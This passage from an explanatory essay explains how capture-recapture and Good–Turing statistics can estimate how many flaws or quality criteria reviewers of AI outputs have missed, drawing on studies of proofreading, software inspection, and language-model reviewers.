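Another way to estimate how many features are missing is to compare what different reviewers find. Biologists count animals in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many animals in the next catch have marks. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) traces a version for proofreaders to the mathematician George Pólya in 1975. If two people find *a* and *b* errors, with *c* in common, the estimated total is *ab/c*.

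Suppose two reviewers read the same answers from a chatbot. One finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer caught 6 of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If the second reviewer catches half of all flaws, those 10 are half of the total, so there are 20 flaws. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about 4 are still missing.

The same formula gives a rough check on the oral-care study. Interviews yielded 86 needs and the first 8,000 sentences yielded 82, with 74 in common, so the estimated total is 95.3, close to the 94 found in the full study. The agreement is less convincing because the analysts were matching sentences to the interview list as they read, which probably made them better at recognizing needs already on it.

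The method's main weakness is its assumption that one reviewer finding a flaw tells us nothing about whether another will find it, when some flaws are easier for everyone to see. Suppose a chatbot's answers have 10 obvious flaws, which each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching, and 10 subtle ones, which each has a 10% chance of catching. On average, each reviewer finds 9 flaws, 6.5 of which the other also finds, so the estimated total is 9 × 9 / 6.5, or about 12.5. Together they find 11.5, so they would conclude that about one flaw is left, when 8 or 9 are. Flaws that neither reviewer can see have no effect on the estimate. The estimate can also be much too high. If one reviewer checks only facts and the other only tone, for example, they will find few of the same flaws.

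Software engineers have used capture-recapture to decide whether a document needs another inspection. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates its introduction to 1992. In the first application, Eick and colleagues had no document with a known number of defects, so they could only ask inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) provides a better test, using eight inspections of requirements documents by software professionals at NASA. Six to eight people had read each document, which contained between 15 and 29 known defects. The researchers regrouped the readers into smaller teams and compared the estimates from several formulas with the true totals.

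The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no formula was both accurate and stable enough to use. With three, the jackknife, which Briand and colleagues preferred, was typically 27% too low, and another formula once gave 15 times the true number. With four or more, the best formulas allowed some defects to be harder to find than others. Their typical error was below 20%, though individual estimates still varied widely. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that estimates were too low, and improved them with a correction based on past experience.

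Briand and colleagues mention two alternatives. One is to ask inspectors how many defects they think remain. In an earlier study, the typical error of these guesses was zero. The other is to plant known defects and see what share the inspectors catch, but planted defects tend to be easier to find than natural ones. Someone also has to think of a kind of defect before planting it, so this method can't measure how well inspectors find kinds that nobody anticipated.

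### Could this work for critiques of AI outputs?

A team has to decide when two comments describe the same quality before it can estimate how many features are missing. In the example of the two reviewers, suppose an editor decides that 3 of the 6 matches pair different complaints, such as "flattering" and "too eager to agree". The overlap falls to 3 and the estimated total doubles to 40. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies similar statistics to the situations that a deployed machine-learning system may encounter, and it also has to define a "species" before it can estimate how many are unseen.

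The reviewers would need to read the same answers from the same version of the model. Biologists similarly assume that no animals arrive or leave between catches. Training breaks this assumption, because some flaws disappear and others, such as self-praise, become common. A team could save a copy of the model, have everyone review answers from that copy, and make a new estimate after further training. The reviewers can also change, since they may form new criteria as they read. Even a perfect estimate would cover only the flaws present in those answers.

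Invented flaws also distort the count. If the first reviewer had listed 6 additional flaws that don't exist, the estimate would rise from 20 to 30. This is a particular concern with critics like CriticGPT, which reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Someone would have to verify each flaw before counting it.

Language models could supply the four or more reviewers cheaply, and they don't all find the same things. Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, examined 154 confirmed defects from one software team, where two to four models had reviewed each piece of work. Of these, 87 were caught by only one model and 43 by exactly two. But nearly all the confirmed defects came from the models' own reports, so the data can't show how many defects all the models missed. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), people and AI systems that reviewed the same research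 papers mostly flagged different paragraphs, so an estimate based only on models could leave out much of what people would notice.

A team that receives a steady stream of comments may find it more useful to estimate how likely the next one is to name a new quality. The Good–Turing method estimates this by dividing the number of qualities mentioned exactly once by the total number of mentions. If 500 comments each name one quality, and 15 qualities have been mentioned once, about 3% of further comments should name a new one. This estimate does not indicate whether the new quality would be trivial or as important as Attack. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the method to help estimate how many distinct meanings a language model's answers contain.

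The closest recent attempt to estimate what is missing from a set of written criteria comes from Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. They were looking for the best prompt for a given task, such as judging whether a text is concise, and treated each short instruction that improved the results as a species. For "concise wording", one such instruction was "no filler words". They collected instructions from the web, from a language model and from an existing prompt optimizer, then estimated the total as

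S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

where S is the number of different instructions found, f₁ is the number found exactly once and f₂ is the number found exactly twice. Many single finds suggest that there is much left to discover. Applied to Griffin and Hauser's interviews, where the three numbers are 220, 38 and 43, the formula gives 236 needs. That fits with their estimate of 245, because the formula is designed to give a minimum.

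Spangher and colleagues also extrapolated how much the undiscovered instructions would improve a prompt. When they tested this method on instructions they had already found, the typical error was small for predictions up to eight instructions ahead. But they were counting ways to express a known criterion, whereas a designer with a missing feature doesn't yet have the criterion. They also stress that their estimates cover only instructions that their three sources could eventually produce.

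Another of their results shows where those sources might fall short. They tested how well one language model could convey 1,270 criteria to another by labeling examples, and fitted curves to how this improved with model capability. For 65 criteria, the curves leveled off below the researchers' threshold, and a far more capable model, GPT-5.6, also fell short on all 65. Many of these criteria depended on social groups and identities, such as a community's in-jokes. Earlier studies had measured human agreement on 37 of the 65 and found it moderate or strong for 76% of those. Agreement among a panel of model-written critics could therefore suggest that little was left to find, even if the panel had missed qualities that people can readily recognize.
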